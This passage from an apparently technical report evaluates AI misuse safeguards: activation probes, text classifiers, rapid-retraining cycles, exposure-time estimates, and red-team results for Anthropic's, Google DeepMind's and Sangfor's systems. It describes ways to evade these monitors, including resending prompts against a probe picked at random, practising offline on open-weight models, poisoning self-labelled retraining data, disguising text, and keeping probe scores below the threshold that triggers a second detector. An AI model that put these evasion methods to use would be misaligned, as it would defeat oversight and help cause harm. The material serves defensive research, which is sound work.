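Limiting an attacker's attempts may matter more than limiting its feedback. Kramár and colleagues gave an attacker model up to ten turns to get a harmful request past a monitor. After each turn, the attacker received feedback on whether it had evaded the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The attacker did no better than it would have by repeating its first attempt ten times. The test covered 100 requests, and a more capable attacker might make better use of the feedback.

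Repeated attempts also weaken a defence that picks a probe at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit randomness by resending a prompt until it succeeds. If one probe in four misses an attack, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. The provider could assign each account a fixed probe instead, although an attacker could open several accounts.

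Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the probe, so retraining the probe doesn't affect them. A probe can still protect a service that a company builds on an open-weight model. But attackers can download the same model and practise their attacks offline, with no limit on attempts and no risk of a ban. If the developer has also published the probe, attackers can practise against an exact copy of it.

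A developer can't withdraw a probe once it has been published. Companies that don't install an update remain vulnerable to every attack found since their version was released, and each update gives attackers a new copy to study. A company that trains its own probe and keeps it private is better protected, especially if the probe depends on a secret key, but attackers can still test attacks on a substitute probe.

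### How long is the system exposed?

Suppose a provider takes $T_d$ days to discover a working attack and $T_r$ days to put a refitted probe into service. Attackers then need $T_a$ days to find the next working attack. Over many rounds, the share of time during which a working attack exists is

$$E=\frac{T_d+T_r}{T_d+T_r+T_a}$$

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the formula behaves.

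| Assumed scenario | $T_d$ (days) | $T_r$ (days) | $T_a$ (days) | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 14 | 50% |
| Faster refit | 10 | 1 | 14 | 44% |
| Faster discovery | 2 | 4 | 14 | 30% |
| Both improvements | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18% |
| Attacks ten times harder to find | 10 | 4 | 140 | 9% |
| Ten independent attackers | 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 91% |
| Both improvements, ten-minute attack | 2 | 1 | 0.007 | 99.8% |

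Saving a day on discovery reduces exposure as much as saving a day on refitting, but discovery takes longer in this example, so there is more time to save. The last row assumes that an attack takes ten minutes, as an embedding attack did against an ordinary probe. Even a three-day response then leaves the system exposed almost all the time. Raising the attack time to ten hours, as OAT did, would still leave it exposed 88% of the time.

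The formula assumes that the provider eventually discovers every attack and that each refit fully blocks the latest one. If an attacker keeps an attack private, the provider may never learn of it and so never retrain against it. The formula also measures time rather than harm, so an attack known to one person counts as much as one that thousands are using.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that quick updates work best when each failure does little damage or when misuse requires a long series of exchanges. If a single answer can cause serious harm, blocking the attack a day later may be too late.

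A red team can prevent exposure by finding an attack before outsiders do. This works only if outsiders would have found the same attack or one similar enough for the refitted probe to catch. If working attacks are as abundant as Bailey and colleagues suggest, outsiders may well find one that the refitted probe misses.

### What each round costs

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives the most detailed timings, for a text guardrail run by the security company Sangfor. These are the vendor's own figures. In a typical round, staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes about 5 hours to generate some 4,000 training examples and 3 hours to check them, and fine-tuning takes about 6 hours on eight processors. The total is about 16 hours, or 24 when the model needs another stage of training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

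Refitting a probe takes much less compute than refitting this 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, using activations from a single layer saved to disk. But even if refitting were instant, the other steps in each round of Sangfor's process would still take 10 hours. Refitting can also require much more compute if the training data includes very long prompts, which increased the compute for training by a factor of 22 for Kramár and colleagues.

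Finding and labelling attacks is harder to automate. To avoid the cost of human labels, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining the detector on its own labels. An attack that fools the detector might then enter the training data labelled as benign. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to find new attacks for training. In tests by Sangfor's researchers, the OOD detector never flagged two new categories of harmful content written in ordinary language, so the guardrail never adapted to them.

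Sangfor has staff confirm each threat before training starts, partly to make the process hard to poison. Without this check, an attacker could try to plant misleading examples that teach the guardrail to ignore an attack or to block legitimate users.

The provider then has to test the new version on benign traffic, which takes a large sample when the acceptable false positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 benign conversations produce only about 5 false alarms, too few to tell reliably whether the rate has risen by half. A sample of 100,000 produces about 50, with a typical random variation of 7. Cunningham and colleagues measured their flag rate by scoring live traffic for a month without blocking anything. If every refit had to wait for a test that long, exposure at the starting point in the table would rise from 50% to about 75%.

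Providers can also retrain on a schedule. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) lets the operator choose how often to update its collection of known attacks, for example weekly or monthly. If attacks are discovered at random times, a monthly schedule would delay the response by about 15 days on average.

### Do refitted safeguards catch variants?

Refitting on a few observed attacks can work well against similar ones. Peng and colleagues gave each defence a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy for the defence to train on. The best defence was a fine-tuned language model that screened prompts. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests written in a different code. Its threshold kept false refusals close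 to the original rate.

Much of this was due to the generated variations. The average success rate across both kinds of test was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set.

A probe might generalise less well than the fine-tuned model. Of the five defences, the one most similar to a linear probe was a logistic regression on a numerical summary of each prompt, produced by a separate model. Its performance fell more sharply on altered attacks than the fine-tuned model's. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, so no attacker was searching for weaknesses in the updated defence. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might design attacks around them.

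Sangfor's results from 2026 show how much retraining on one threat helps with others. The table gives F1 scores on the six threats that prompted Sangfor's six updates. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), and a perfect score is 100.

| New threat, in order of training | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
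|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update largely solved the threat it targeted, and the guardrail remained good at detecting earlier ones. But updates helped much less with threats the guardrail had not yet been trained on. Five updates for other threats raised the score for mathematical symbols by about 11 points, and the update that targeted the symbols added another 28.

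The updated guardrail also scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks that use the same three jailbreak techniques but were not in its training data, up from between 71 and 82 before the update. This supports the idea that retraining generalises to variants of a known technique. It doesn't show that the guardrail would resist an attacker who adapts to the update, because the published attacks were not aimed at the new version.

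F1 also doesn't show whether an update improved recall or reduced false positives. On role-play, recall barely changed, from 97.4% to 97.7%, while the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged fell from 67% to under 2%. The update helped mainly by allowing more harmless role-play. Sangfor reports that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months, failing only on an attack in a language with little training data.

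### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they are protecting. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score is 55% of the probe's raw score plus 45% of the classifier's.

Human red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier ones for rewards of up to \$35,000. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

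| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The system with a probe was by far the cheapest and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. That lower rate could easily be luck, because testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and the two-classifier system's rate would have produced only about 1.7. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system with a probe to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. However, experts working outside the reward programme found such attacks on the two-classifier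 system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe check only the user's prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to do the same task.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
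| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed fewer jailbreaks than plain requests, perhaps because the jailbreak text itself looked suspicious. It did much worse on attacks disguised as stories, which another model wrote without feedback from the probe.

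When the probe handled the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either detector alone. A cheaper version of this combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty in these error estimates is large.

Neither company's paper reports retraining a probe on attacks aimed at it. Kramár and colleagues used their jailbreaks and disguised attacks only for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on attacks from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train classifiers, which suggests that other red-teamers' attacks had been. But they don't compare the probe before and after training on such attacks, so we can't tell from the paper what retraining contributed.

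### Does an attacker have to fool both detectors?

A text classifier and a probe have different weaknesses. An attacker may hide an answer's meaning from a text classifier by having the model use code words, but the model still has to process the real meaning, which a probe might detect. An attack that disguises the activations may leave the answer in plain words that the classifier can read. To fool both, the attacker needs text and activations that look harmless while the model gives useful help.

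Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that the probe and a text classifier complement each other. Across about 7,000 red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

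Disguising text can also make the model less capable. Two attacks on Anthropic's older system split up requests and obscured answers. They reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

However, both companies save money by running the second detector only when the probe's score is high enough, so an attacker can avoid it by keeping the score below that level. Suppose the probe misses 5% of attacks at the lower threshold that triggers the second detector and 10% at a higher threshold for blocking, the second detector misses 10%, and their errors are independent. If either can block any exchange, 1% of attacks get through. If the system blocks only when the probe triggers the second detector and that detector flags the exchange, 14.5% get through.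 The real systems should do better than 14.5% because a high probe score also counts towards the final decision.

Evidence on attacks that target both detectors is limited. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the complete system, but they worked through text, and the paper doesn't report an automated search against both detectors' scores. Kramár and colleagues report their combined system's overall error but not its error on disguised attacks.

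In this design, the probe is the first component to retrain, because attacks that it misses never reach the classifier. A provider could look for such attacks by sending the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges the probe lets through. In Anthropic's system, this would increase the classifier's workload by about a sixth. An attack used 100 times would then have a 63% chance of reaching the classifier at least once, and the provider could discover it sooner if the classifier recognises it.
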